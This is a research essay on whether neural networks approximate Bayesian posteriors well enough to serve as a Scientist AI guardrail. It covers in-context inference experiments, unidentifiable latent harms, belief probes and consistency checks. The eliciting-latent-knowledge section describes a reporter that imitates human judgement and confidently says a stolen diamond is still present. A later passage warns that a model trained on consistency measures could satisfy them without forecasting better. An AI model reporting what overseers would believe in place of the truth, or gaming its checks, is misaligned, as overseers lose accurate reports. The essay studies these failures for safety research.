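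Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?*, trained transformers to produce draws from the posterior over a model's hidden parameters, not just predictions. They covered generalized linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes such as counts, and latent factor models, which explain many measurements by a few unseen causes. On real datasets, the draws were similar in quality to those from established Monte Carlo and variational methods. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what the Predictor would have to do, although the researchers still chose a fairly simple statistical model and could simulate from it.

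### Predicting how a network responds to change

A network can match the average loss of exact inference and still use the data differently. Feder and Urbanke therefore worked out how the exact Bayesian predictor would respond to the shuffled labels described earlier and to three other unusual situations, then checked whether transformers responded the same way.

The first again used symbols that stood for pairs of coordinates, and the rules for one or both coordinates changed after 256 symbols. The exact predictor's prior excluded such changes, so the predictor kept treating old and new data as coming from the same source. Because it handles the coordinates separately, changing both should add exactly twice as much loss as changing one. After 1,024 symbols, twice the added loss from one change was 0.345 bits per symbol, and the transformer's added loss from two changes was 0.350. Feder and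 Urbanke note that any predictor that treated the coordinates separately and symmetrically would show the same doubling, but the transformer's loss also followed the exact predictor's before and after the change.

Another test examined predictions made when a symbol appeared for the first time and the network had no record of what usually followed it. In one family of sources, all symbols shared a preference for certain successors, which the exact predictor could learn from the other symbols. In the hardest case, a method that only counted symbols was 0.211 bits worse than exact inference, while the transformer was 0.012 bits worse, with a standard error of 0.011. A transformer trained on a family without a shared preference correctly gave nearly equal probabilities to all successors.

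The last test measured how much a predictor gained from the order of the symbols. Feder and Urbanke trained one transformer on normal sequences and another on shuffled ones, and compared their losses on normal sequences. In one setting, using the order reduced the exact predictor's loss by 0.262 bits per symbol and the transformer's by 0.263. When the order carried no information, looking for patterns in it slightly increased both losses.

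These tests are demanding because the exact predictor's responses follow from the prior and the source family, and nothing is fitted to the network. They make it less likely that the transformer matched the average loss through compensating errors. They don't show how it computed its answers, and Feder and Urbanke say that agreement in loss does not establish posterior computation. How the network computes its answers matters most for predicting its behaviour on queries that nobody can check.

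### Which prior the network learns

The experiments so far drew new problems throughout training. A network trained repeatedly on the same limited set of problems could learn either of two priors, which lead to different posteriors.

In 2023, Raventós and colleagues trained transformers on linear regression data generated from a fixed set of weight vectors, which they had drawn from a Gaussian distribution. When the set was small, the network acted as if only those vectors were possible. When it exceeded a certain size, the network acted as if any vector from the Gaussian could occur. They called the second behaviour non-Bayesian because it doesn't match the posterior under the distribution the network was trained on.

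Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same pattern in three tasks. In the simplest, the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the type of the next ball. The researchers compared its predictions with two exact posteriors. One, the memorizing predictor, assumes that the urn is one of those used in training, and the other, the generalizing predictor, allows any mix of balls. They scored the network from 0, for a perfect match with the generalizing predictor, to 1, for a perfect match with the memorizing one.

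Suppose, as a simple example of this scale, that the training coins have biases of 0.2 and 0.8, which the developers drew from a uniform prior. After seven heads in ten flips, the memorizing predictor gives heads a probability of 0.798, and the generalizing predictor gives 0.667. If we measure distance by the difference in probability, a network that predicts 0.70 scores about 0.25. The scale doesn't show how far a network is from both predictors, so Wurgaft and colleagues also report the distances themselves.

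With few training problems, the network matched the memorizing predictor, and with many it matched the generalizing one. With an intermediate number, it started close to the generalizing predictor and moved to the memorizing one as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. Memorizing fits the training data better, but it requires a more complex solution when there are more problems. The time before the network switches grows more than proportionally with the number of problems.

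Which network has departed from the posterior depends on the prior the developers intended. If they intended the fixed set, the generalizing network is wrong, and further training can correct it. If the set was only a sample from the intended prior, further training can move the network away from the intended posterior even as its training loss improves. More computing power therefore brings a network closer only to the posterior that its training procedure defines.

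### Outside the training conditions

Agarwal and colleagues trained a transformer on the hidden Markov task using sequences of 20 steps. At 50 steps its average error was 0.029 bits, almost 400 times higher than at 20, though still small. They also trained a version without attention in its last two layers. Its error at 20 steps was 0.0016 bits, so they would have seen little wrong with it if they had tested only at the training length. At 50 steps its error was 1.79 bits, compared with a maximum entropy of 2.32 bits for five possibilities.

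The same paper compared four architectures on both tasks. Mamba and LSTMs read a sequence one step at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) receives the whole sequence at once but has neither attention nor a running summary.

| Architecture | Entropy error on the code task (bits) | Entropy error on the hidden Markov task (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 |
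| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 |

The LSTM was about as accurate as the transformer on the code task but did as badly as the MLP on the hidden Markov task. Testers could not have predicted the second result from the first. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that an LSTM can keep a list of used symbols but has trouble updating a belief about a changing state. They add that the results describe what each architecture learned under their training procedure, and that better training might narrow the differences.

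A single network can handle two closely related queries in different ways. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.42-million-parameter transformer on several interleaved series of points. Each series followed its own fixed rotation, and a label indicated which series would resume. Given enough earlier points, the first and second points after the label could both be predicted exactly, and both predictions required the rotation shown earlier.

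The network learned to predict the second point much earlier in training than the first. It predicted the second point mostly by inferring the series from the first point and ignoring the label, but it had to use the label to predict the first point. The researchers found that separate circuits of connections produced the two predictions. Partway through training, a test on second points alone would have made the network look close to exact inference. The researchers saw a similar delay in a translation task with OLMo, a language model with published versions from different stages of training.

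### From small problems to large ones

The largest transformers in Feder and Urbanke's experiments had 26 million parameters and predicted sequences of at most 64 different symbols. Concluding from such results that a large Predictor would also be close to its posterior requires assuming that several things stay the same as the problem grows.

The posterior remains, by design, the only optimum of the training objective at every size. But the network and its training must remain adequate as the inference gets harder, the training data must still represent the intended prior, and the queries in use must still resemble those covered in training.

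The best evidence in favour is that errors have usually fallen as networks and training runs grew. Two-layer transformers failed to find hidden structure, but Feder and Urbanke's eight-layer versions, with more training, nearly closed the gap. The architecture didn't need a special design for each posterior, and the transformers' responses to change agreed quantitatively with exact inference. Some networks also work on problems larger than those in training. Kang and colleagues note that TabPFNv2, a prior-data fitted network for tables, remains competitive with up to 10,000 examples, although it trained on at most 2,048 at a time. However, that comparison is of predictive performance rather than distance to a posterior.

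Wakayama and Suzuki take the optimistic view furthest. They argue that language models train on so much text that one can treat the amount as infinite, which would leave only the uncertainty of exact inference. Their own upper limit gives reason for doubt. If the exact predictor is as smooth as their theorem allows, and the network has the best size for its training data, the main part of the limit shrinks in proportion to

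(number of training examples)^(−2/(d + 2))

where d is the number of input variables plus one. With one input variable, reducing this part tenfold takes 100 times as many examples. With 99 input variables it takes 10⁵¹ times as many. Real problems may have structure that makes them much easier than this, and an upper limit doesn't say how large the error will actually be. But for inputs as complex as a description of the world, the theorem provides no useful guarantee.

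Kang and colleagues showed how a transformer could compute a Gaussian process posterior by improving an estimate at each layer. For a standard kind of Gaussian process, the number of layers sufficient for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations. Their trained networks were more flexible than this construction, but for a fixed depth and training range, the error still grew with the number of observations.

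Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, which means that no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as the networks grow. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that guaranteeing even an approximate answer is NP-hard. These theorems make it unlikely that any trained model of practical size could be close to the posterior on every query, but they concern the worst cases, and the queries that matter may be easier.

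The choice of test problems makes this worse. Testers can compute a reference posterior only when there is a formula for it, a short list of hypotheses, or a sampler that works well, and these problems are also likely to be easier for a network to learn. Large problems without a reference would probably be harder even for a proportionally larger network.

Even a small constant error per prediction may be too large for long sequences. Feder and Urbanke's largest models were within 0.01 bits per symbol of exact inference. Over 1,024 symbols, such errors could add up to about 10 bits, which would put the probability of the whole sequence off by a factor of about 1,000. A guardrail that judges a long plan may depend on joint probabilities like this one.

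Researchers can partly test whether errors measured on small problems predict errors on larger ones. They could measure the error on causal diagrams of three, four and five variables, predict the error for six, and then check the prediction by enumerating all 3.8 million six-variable diagrams. If the prediction failed, there would be little reason to trust an extrapolation to a much larger problem. Success would support the step from five variables to six, but would provide little evidence about a system with millions of variables.

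Developers could also give the large system itself problems with known posteriors, written in ordinary language and mixed with other queries. This would avoid any assumption about the size of the network, and errors on such simple problems would be strong evidence against the claim that the system is close to its posterior. Correct answers would be harder to interpret, because a system could learn the formula for coin flips and use quite different methods for questions about the world. The transformer trained by Daniels and colleagues similarly used different circuits for two consecutive points in the same series.

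## Latent quantities and what data can say about them

Much of what a guardrail has to estimate, such as whether a plan would hurt someone or whether a person's claim is true, is never recorded directly. These are latent variables, like a coin's bias, but testers can do much less with them.

For the coin, a simulator records the true θ, so all the earlier tests apply unchanged. But a latent variable such as whether "this advice harmed the patient" is described only in words. Nobody has a program that generates realistic cases with correct answers, so testers have to use real records, which may contain very little information about harm.

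### Harms that nobody reports

Suppose a clinic receives a report of harm in 10% of cases, and nobody ever reports a harm that didn't happen. Two models of the clinic fit this equally well:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with harm | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that a harm leads to a report | 1 | 1/3 |
| Cases with a report | 10% | 10% |
| Probability of harm if there is no report | 0 | 0.22 |

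Both models treat the cases as independent and give each a 10% chance of a report, so they always make the same predictions about reports and have the same expected log loss, 0.469 bits per case. They differ only in the probability of harm they assign to cases without a report. Under model B, unreported harms make up 20% of all cases, and 90% of cases have no report, so the probability of harm in a case without a report is 0.20/0.90, or about 0.22.

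Someone who starts with an even prior over the two models will keep it, because every new case has the same likelihood under both. The exact posterior probability of harm without a report therefore stays at 0.11, however many cases they observe. A network that answered 0.02 or 0.20 would have a clear approximation error, but no test on reports could detect it, because the network's predictions of reports could still be perfect. A quantity is called identifiable if unlimited observable data would determine it, so the rate of reports is identifiable here but the rate of harm isn't.

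A simulator removes this problem. Testers could pick model A or B at random, generate a case, and record whether harm occurred. Among simulated cases without a report, 11% would involve harm, so testers could see that a network that output 0.20 was miscalibrated. The Predictor is harder to test because its testers would have no simulator of the world and, for many questions, no data that determine the answer.

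Data can also narrow the range of an unidentifiable quantity without determining its value. Suppose the rate of harm and the chance of a report have independent uniform priors between 0 and 1. With unlimited reports, we would learn only that their product is 0.1. That rules out rates of harm below 10%, but the posterior for the rate still covers 10% to 100%, with a median of about 32%.

Thorough investigation of unreported cases can settle the matter. If investigators examined 20 such cases and found no harm, the result would favour model A by about 150 to 1, but a single harmed patient would rule model A out. Whether a quantity is identifiable therefore depends on what people could observe, and a claim about the Predictor's accuracy on harm should specify which observations would count as evidence for or against it.

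The direction of cause and effect raises the same difficulty. If people who take a supplement are healthier, the supplement may improve health or healthy people may be more likely to take it, and both explanations can fit passive observations equally well. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a forum post, objects that a system trained only on passive data can't learn the correct causal model without acting or making causal assumptions. This is true of passive data, but the Predictor's dataset would include the results of past experiments. Bengio and colleagues also exclude causal models in which a cause comes after its effect. Many causal questions would remain open, and on those the posterior would again depend on the prior.

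### Recovering beliefs from predictions

The coin's bias, θ, is a much easier case. Nobody observes it, but a long enough run of flips determines it to any desired precision. In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti proved that the same is true of infinite exchangeable sequences of flips, where exchangeable means that reordering the outcomes never changes their probability. Any such sequence has the same distribution as one produced by drawing θ from some prior and then repeatedly flipping a coin with that bias, and θ is the long-run fraction of heads.

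A prediction rule can contain an implicit prior. For example, a program could give the next coin flip a probability of heads of (heads so far + 1)/(flips so far + 2) and generate its own flips using that probability. The fraction of heads in each run converges to a value that varies from run to run. Over many runs, these values are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, which matches the prior that the rule was derived from.

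Predictive Monte Carlo, a method due to Fortini and Petrone, uses this fact to recover a model's beliefs. Aswadi and colleagues applied it to transformers, and it is how they obtained a distribution close to Beta(6, 28) from a network that only predicts flips:

1. Give the network the observed flips, here 5 ones and 27 zeros.
2. Draw the next flip using the network's own probability, add it to the sequence, and continue for many flips.
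3. Compute the fraction of ones in the completed sequence. This is one draw from the network's posterior over θ.
4. Return to the observed flips and repeat until there are enough draws for a histogram.

Starting from an empty sequence gives the network's prior, which also closely matched the uniform prior used in training. The same approach works for other latent variables that a long run would reveal. In linear regression, the tester supplies random inputs, the network supplies the responses, and fitting a line to these pairs gives one draw of the weights. For a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before, the tester counts how often each symbol follows each other symbol.

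Stopping the simulated flips too early makes the draws of θ too similar. After seven heads in ten flips, the exact posterior for θ has a standard deviation of 0.131. Even with perfect predictions, the fraction of heads across all flips, including the original ten, has a standard deviation of only 0.097 after 10 more flips and 0.126 after 100 more.

Aswadi and colleagues developed this approach because they consider the usual comparison of predictions fragile. In their example, a regression has two unknown weights and a single observation, with both inputs equal to 1 and an output of 1. One prior is Gaussian, and the other favours some weights being zero. Both posteriors have a mean of 0.5 for each weight, so for new inputs of 1 and −1 both give an average prediction of 0. But the predictive distribution has a single peak under the Gaussian prior and two peaks, one on each side of 0, under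 the other. Comparing only average predictions would not distinguish the two posteriors.

The difference also mattered in their urn experiment, which was similar to that of Wurgaft and colleagues. The recovered posterior showed the same shift from memorizing to generalizing as the number of urns grew, but the predictions didn't show it at the input length they tested. Predictive Monte Carlo gets the missing information from the joint predictions over many steps.

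The method assumes that the network's own predictions define a sequence that is exchangeable, or becomes so in the long run. This holds if the network's prediction doesn't drift, on average, as it generates its own data. For example, after seven heads in ten flips, the exact prediction for heads is 8/12. It rises to 9/13 if the next flip is a head and falls to 8/13 if it is a tail, but the average, weighted by the chance of each, is still 8/12. A trained network only approximates this, and Aswadi and colleagues say nobody can currently prove that a real transformer meets such conditions. Other researchers tried to check a weaker version of the condition on TabPFN, but the test needs so many simulations that the results have been inconclusive. Without knowing whether the conditions hold, Aswadi and colleagues couldn't interpret the mismatch they found on unusual regression inputs. They also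 don't know whether the method would work for language models.

Even with a perfect network, predictive Monte Carlo recovers only what a long run of observations would determine. If a model of the clinic generated reports indefinitely, the fraction of cases with a report would converge to 10%, but the tester would learn nothing about the model's probabilities for unreported harm.

### Reading beliefs from activations

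Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models. In the main example, Mess3, the hidden state takes one of three values, so the exact posterior is three probabilities that add up to 1 and can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Over all possible inputs, these points form a fractal.

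They recorded the network's activations (the numbers it computes internally) and fitted a linear formula, called a linear probe, to predict the three exact probabilities from them. The probe's output closely reproduced the fractal. The network had been trained only on the visible symbols, without access to the hidden states or the posterior.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) explains why prediction alone can produce this. In a hidden Markov model, the probability of every possible continuation is a linear function of one vector that summarises the past, so a network that stores this vector can predict the future from it alone. If two pasts lead to the same predictions for every continuation, distinguishing them does not improve the network's predictions. Representing the probability of unreported harm would likewise not improve the predictions of a network trained on the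 clinic's reports.

Mess3 also leaves some doubt about what the probe found. With three states and three symbols, the posterior and the next-symbol probabilities are linear functions of each other, so a network that tracked only the next symbol would give the same result. Shai and colleagues also studied a process in which different posteriors can share a next-symbol prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tested more processes, using ordinary language models that read long sequences from 40 different hidden Markov models. The researchers compared how well probes recovered the exact posterior with a baseline, how well they would do if the models tracked only next-symbol probabilities. The advantage over this baseline was larger for the processes where theory predicted a larger one, and absent for Mess3, as the linear relationship implies.

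*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moved closer to natural language by hiding a variable with eight possible states in ordinary-looking text. A probe recovered a noisier version of the ideal observer's posterior from the trained model. A control model that had seen the eight states equally often could also identify the current state after enough text, because the text alone then provides enough evidence. Before that point, it helps to know which state tends to follow which, and the two models differed in how well they matched the ideal posterior. When the experimenters made this knowledge useless, the two models became indistinguishable.

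*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) tested models that had learned to imitate a Bayesian assistant for choosing flights. The latent variable was what the user cares about in a flight. Probes recovered beliefs consistent with the assistant's before and after the final round of evidence.

In all these cases, the researchers used the known correct posterior to fit the probe. Aswadi and colleagues point out that the work of Shai and colleagues therefore shows that the network encodes the posterior, but gives no way to recover it without already knowing it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tried to do without the correct posterior by searching a pretrained language model for groups of activations that behave like probabilities over a few alternatives. Only one group passed both main checks, which were whether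 it helped to predict the text and whether changing it altered the model's output in the expected way.

A tester could fit a probe on problems with planted variables, whose values are known, and then apply it to questions about harm. The result would be informative only if the model represented harm in the same way as the planted variables. To check that, the tester would again need cases where they know whether harm occurred.

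### Posterior probabilities as mathematical facts

Bengio and colleagues argue that there can be correct answers for the Predictor to learn even about things that cannot be observed. For example, there may be no decisive evidence of whether a person meant to deceive. But the statement "the posterior probability that this person meant to deceive is below 0.3" is still either true or false, because the prior and the dataset determine that probability through Bayes' rule. Bengio and colleagues call such a statement "a determinate mathematical claim".

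The clinic example shows this. With an even prior over the two models, the posterior probability of harm without a report is 0.11, so the statement that it is below 0.15 is true. A network that outputs 0.20 is wrong, even though no future report could reveal the error. Approximation error is therefore well defined even for unidentifiable quantities, as it must be for the Predictor's target to make sense.

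The argument in Bengio's 2025 conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, relies heavily on moving from statements about uncertain events to statements about their probabilities. Bengio treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". A statement about future harm is uncertain, so no amount of computation could justify a firm answer. But a statement that the probability of harm lies between 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite answer that enough computation would reveal. He therefore wants to train the system to give accurate probability intervals for uncertain events.

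The argument leaves two problems, one of which is that the answer depends on the prior. If the prior favours model B by nine to one, the posterior probability of unreported harm is 0.20, and the statement that it is below 0.15 becomes false. Each prior gives a definite answer, and no report is evidence for one answer over the other.

A statement can also have a definite answer that nobody can compute. The paper counts statements about posterior probabilities among those that the training objective constrains, even if no human ever wrote one down. An objective that is zero only at the exact posterior would penalise a wrong answer, but testers couldn't measure the error on questions about the world because they have no reference posterior for them.

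### Whether facts explain what people say

The clinic example also assumes that "harm" has the same fixed meaning in both models. In the Scientist AI design, whenever a record shows someone asserting a claim, the system must consider that the claim's being true may explain why the person asserted it. The design requires the variable labelled "compound C is toxic" to behave as actual toxicity does, although the system may rarely get direct measurements of toxicity.

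Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough data, causal models with factual variables of this kind will dominate the posterior. They argue mainly that one fact can explain many records. Suppose 20 sources comment on compound C, and 18 call it toxic. If each claim were a separate coin flip, the probability of this exact pattern would be about one in a million. If instead the compound is equally likely to be toxic or not, and each source is right 90% of the time, the pattern is about 790 times as probable. The advantage grows as the same explanation fits the claims about other compounds.

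This calculation strongly favours a common cause, but that cause could be a widespread belief that the compound is toxic, which would explain the 20 statements as well as actual toxicity would. Bengio and colleagues reply that beliefs usually have causes in the world, and that a factual variable must also fit measurements, deductions, translations and statements made in other contexts. A variable with a distorted meaning would fit some of this evidence badly or need a longer description, which the prior penalises. If the distorted version needed 30 more bits, a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit would favour the intended meaning by about a billion to one.

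The reply is convincing where some evidence doesn't depend on people's beliefs, such as laboratory measurements of toxicity. It is weaker where all the evidence misses the same cases. Suppose the clinic adds a second source of reports, which also reports harm in 10% of cases. If model B is right and the two sources notice harms independently, both will report harm in only 3.3% of cases, whereas under model A they will always agree. We could then infer the rate of harm from the overlap. But if both sources notice only the most obvious third of harms, they will always agree under model B too, and the rate of harm will again be unidentifiable.

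The paper describes the dominance of factual variables as an empirical premise that developers must validate in a working system. It also acknowledges that skill with language doesn't guarantee that a factual variable has its intended meaning. Developers could look for evidence of a wrong meaning by inspecting the system's proposed explanations and comparing its answers across related questions.

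### Eliciting latent knowledge

A system might represent the truth correctly and still answer a different question from the one a person meant to ask. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing fake, or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in such a case, the AI must represent the theft in some form.

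The obvious solution is to train a second part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases they fully understand, in the hope that the reporter will then answer correctly in cases too complicated for them.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the AI's model of the world and translates it into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and the actions. On the training cases, people's conclusions are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a theft fools the camera, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there.

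As with the clinic's two models, the available data can't separate the two reporters, so the choice depends on the prior or on the tendencies of the training method. But here the relevant information exists inside the AI's model, whereas the clinic's data contain no information about which model is right.

Labelling mistakes would make the problem worse. Suppose people mislabel 1% of 10,000 training cases, and the human simulator predicts every mistake. The direct translator can at best treat the mistakes as random errors, which raises its total log loss by about 808 bits. A prior that favours short descriptions would outweigh this loss only if the translator's description were more than 808 bits shorter than the simulator's.

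The simulator could also do well on calibration tests. If the person it imitates reasons correctly from the video, the simulator's answers are the correct posterior given the video alone, so it could be as well calibrated as the coin forecaster that used only the tenth flip. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a related problem with a proposal to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict. A reporter could earn the reward by picking at random among the situations that a person would consider consistent with the video. When imitating a person is simpler than translating the AI's model, this strategy is also simpler than translating it.

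The Scientist AI design avoids part of the problem by treating a label as a record of what someone said. The Predictor can then attribute a mistaken label to the person's limited view instead of inferring that the label was true. It also has separate queries for "the guard said that the diamond is there" and "the diamond is there". Bengio and colleagues add that the system's explanations use the same natural-language statements as its queries, so auditors can query the intermediate steps.

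Critics of the proposal answer that it still has to solve the original problem, because separate wording doesn't ensure that the second query means what people intend. Suppose the variable "the diamond is there" tracked whether people would eventually conclude that it is there. This would fit every ordinary case, and even past thefts in which someone later discovered a fake. It would differ from the truth only in deceptions that nobody ever discovers, which are among the cases where a guardrail would be most useful. Being Bayesian doesn't by itself exclude this meaning, because how strongly the posterior favours it depends on the prior and the data.

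A guardrail could consider several meanings of "harm" and block a plan if any plausible one implies harm. The critics doubt this is practical. Much of the data fits a meaning under which harm has occurred whenever people can't follow what happened. If the posterior gave this meaning a weight of 2%, every plan too complicated for people to understand would have at least a 2% probability of harm. A strict guardrail would then block all such plans, while a looser one might miss real dangers of similar probability.

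In his talk, Bengio accepts that his approach doesn't fully solve the problem. He expects that the system might sometimes answer "unknown" even when it has learned that a statement is true, but that its confident answers would be reliable with enough data and computation. He considers this sufficient for safety because a guardrail can block any plan that the system isn't confident is safe.

The human simulator is a difficult case for this reply because, when a theft fools the camera, it confidently answers that the diamond is there instead of answering "unknown". Bengio's claim excludes that answer only if the posterior gives appreciable probability to undetected theft, the query has its intended meaning, and the Predictor is close to the posterior on that query. The 2026 paper also describes the problem as "not fully resolved", since the network could contain knowledge that its statements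 don't express. The paper argues that its safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, because a hidden strategy would have to produce many coordinated errors. But a wrong meaning for "harm" could cause many such errors at once.

When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of latent variables might drift. He said he had arguments against this but couldn't completely rule it out. He suggested testing whether the system uses words the same way as an ordinary language model. Such a test could catch gross errors, but ordinary language models learn the meaning of words mostly from what people wrote, so agreement with them would be least informative about situations that people consistently misjudge.

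## Checks for answers nobody can verify

Bengio said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that most topics on which people want an AI's predictions have no ground truth. For example, the only records of what people really want are claims, which often conflict. Testers without an answer key can still compare a model's answers with each other, with its results on questions with known answers, or with the answers of other judges.

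### Expected changes of mind

Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect new evidence to move their probability in a particular direction, because if they did, they should have moved it already. For example, if they start with a uniform prior on a coin's bias and see seven heads in ten flips, the next flip will change their probability of heads, but on average it stays at 8/12. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. Testers can check whether a model's probabilities have this property without knowing the coin's bias.

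In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran this test on language models from Llama 2 to GPT-4. They gave each model 50 flips of a coin with a bias of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 and had it generate many continuations. If the model treats the flips as a Bayesian would, the average share of heads shouldn't drift as a continuation gets longer, and later changes shouldn't correlate with the flips already generated. The researchers compared the drift and correlation with those in continuations generated by an exact Bayesian predictor.

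With continuations of 25 flips, most results fell within the exact predictor's 95% interval, with GPT-4 as the main exception. With 100 flips, more results fell outside it. The models did worse on other data. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on written records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

Small errors can explain some of the failures on long continuations. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each flip has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 flips and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues concentrated on short continuations for this reason.

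They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but the evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the models don't behave like a Bayesian who considers the order of the flips irrelevant. A model that generates text one symbol at a time defines a single joint distribution over sequences, and for any fixed future event that distribution automatically satisfies the averaging rule. The test instead compares the next flip with a later one, and their probabilities need to match only if order doesn't matter. A Bayesian who suspected that someone might swap the coin halfway through could fail this test. Nobody specified a prior for these models, so the test can't distinguish an unusual prior from poor inference. For a Predictor with a specified prior, testers could state in the query that all the flips come from one coin, and a failure would then be an approximation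 error.

Later work mostly accepts that order affects the models' predictions but disagrees about how much it matters. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) keeps the order-independent predictor as the ideal and treats the effect of order as a deviation from it. Chlon and colleagues (2025) argued that the effect comes from the way transformers encode position, and that predictions averaged over many orderings of the same examples are close to Bayesian. This result about averages is of little help for a guardrail that receives its evidence in one order and answers once.

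He, Qiu and colleagues (2025) applied the martingale idea to open-ended questions, including forecasts and reviews of academic papers. They recorded a model's probability for a statement before and after it reasoned, and checked whether the starting value predicted the direction of the change. It often did, and models moved further towards the answer they had already rated more likely. This version doesn't depend on the order of observations, because it tracks the probability of one fixed statement. Where correct answers were available, larger violations of the martingale property were associated with lower accuracy.

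A predictable change in a network's prediction is therefore good evidence of a fault. Passing the check is only weak evidence that the network approximates the posterior well, since a network that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 never changes its prediction and passes perfectly.

### Arbitrage between forecasts

The martingale property is one of many rules that probabilities must obey. Another is that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. If a Predictor gives both a probability of 0.6, at least one of these answers must differ from P_n by 0.1 or more. Inconsistent answers therefore give a lower bound on the approximation error, even when nobody can compute the posterior or observe the outcome.

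Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured inconsistency as the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. The trader can move the price of a statement from p to p′. This earns ln(p′/p) if the statement is true and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it is false. For the statement and its negation at 0.6 each, the trader moves both prices to 0.5 and earns the same amount whichever is true:

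ln(0.5/0.6) + ln(0.5/0.4) = −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

This profit is also the log loss the forecaster would certainly have saved by answering 0.5 twice. The measure penalises inconsistency more heavily near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 to a statement and its negation score 0.010, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057, although both pairs have sums 0.1 away from 1. The researchers counted any score of 0.01 or more as a violation.

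They tested eight models from 2024, some with two kinds of prompt, on 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 questions generated from news articles. All the questions resolved after the models' training data ended. They then correlated the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores. A positive correlation means the more inconsistent forecasters were less accurate. The last column below follows from the rules.

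| Check | Rule | Platform questions | News questions | Does always answering 0.5 pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Same answer to both wordings | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
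| Two-step conditional | The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 | No |

The expected-evidence check is another form of the martingale rule, and its violations had little connection with accuracy. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks, failing only the two conditional checks and one on the probability that at least one of two events happens. On the news questions, violations of these three checks also had the strongest correlations with accuracy, probably because a forecaster can satisfy the other seven by being vague.

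The correlation of 0.92 is the highest of the 40 that the paper reports for individual checks, across two question sets and two measures of inconsistency. It is probably partly luck, although the conditional check did well in all four combinations. General ability also explains part of the relationship, as the paper acknowledges. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated at 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores, not far below the 0.62 and 0.49 for all ten checks combined. With so few forecasters, these differences are too small to establish that consistency predicts accuracy better than an exam does.

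Paleka and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent by asking it several related questions and replacing its answers with the prices the trader would have set. This reduced violations of the checks they used, but didn't reliably improve its results on other checks or its accuracy on real outcomes. They warn that a model trained on a consistency measure could learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. The warning applies to Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues say that removing inconsistencies drives its training. A Predictor's results on the kinds of check used in its training would therefore be much less informative than its results on new kinds.

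Testers can also compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers inferred a single underlying belief from a model's answers to probability questions and used it to predict the model's choices. The predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation for highly capable models and much less for weaker ones. A large mismatch would be a reason to doubt that a model's stated probabilities guide its decisions, but even a good match doesn't show that the underlying belief is correct.

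### Claims and reports of claims

The Predictor has to distinguish a fact from someone's assertion of it. Bengio and colleagues propose testing this with minimal pairs, which are queries that differ only in the feature under test. One query might be the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, and the other the claim that the Flat Earth Society's website stated this in 2025. The Predictor should give the first a probability close to 0 and the second a probability close to 1. If it gave both a probability close to 1, it would be treating questions about the world as questions about what people say.

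The paper suggests several related tests. A statement should get the same probability when it is reworded or translated. If one statement implies another, the implied statement should be at least as probable. The probabilities of two contradictory statements should add up to no more than 1. The paper gives no results from these tests and lists the empirical work as future work.

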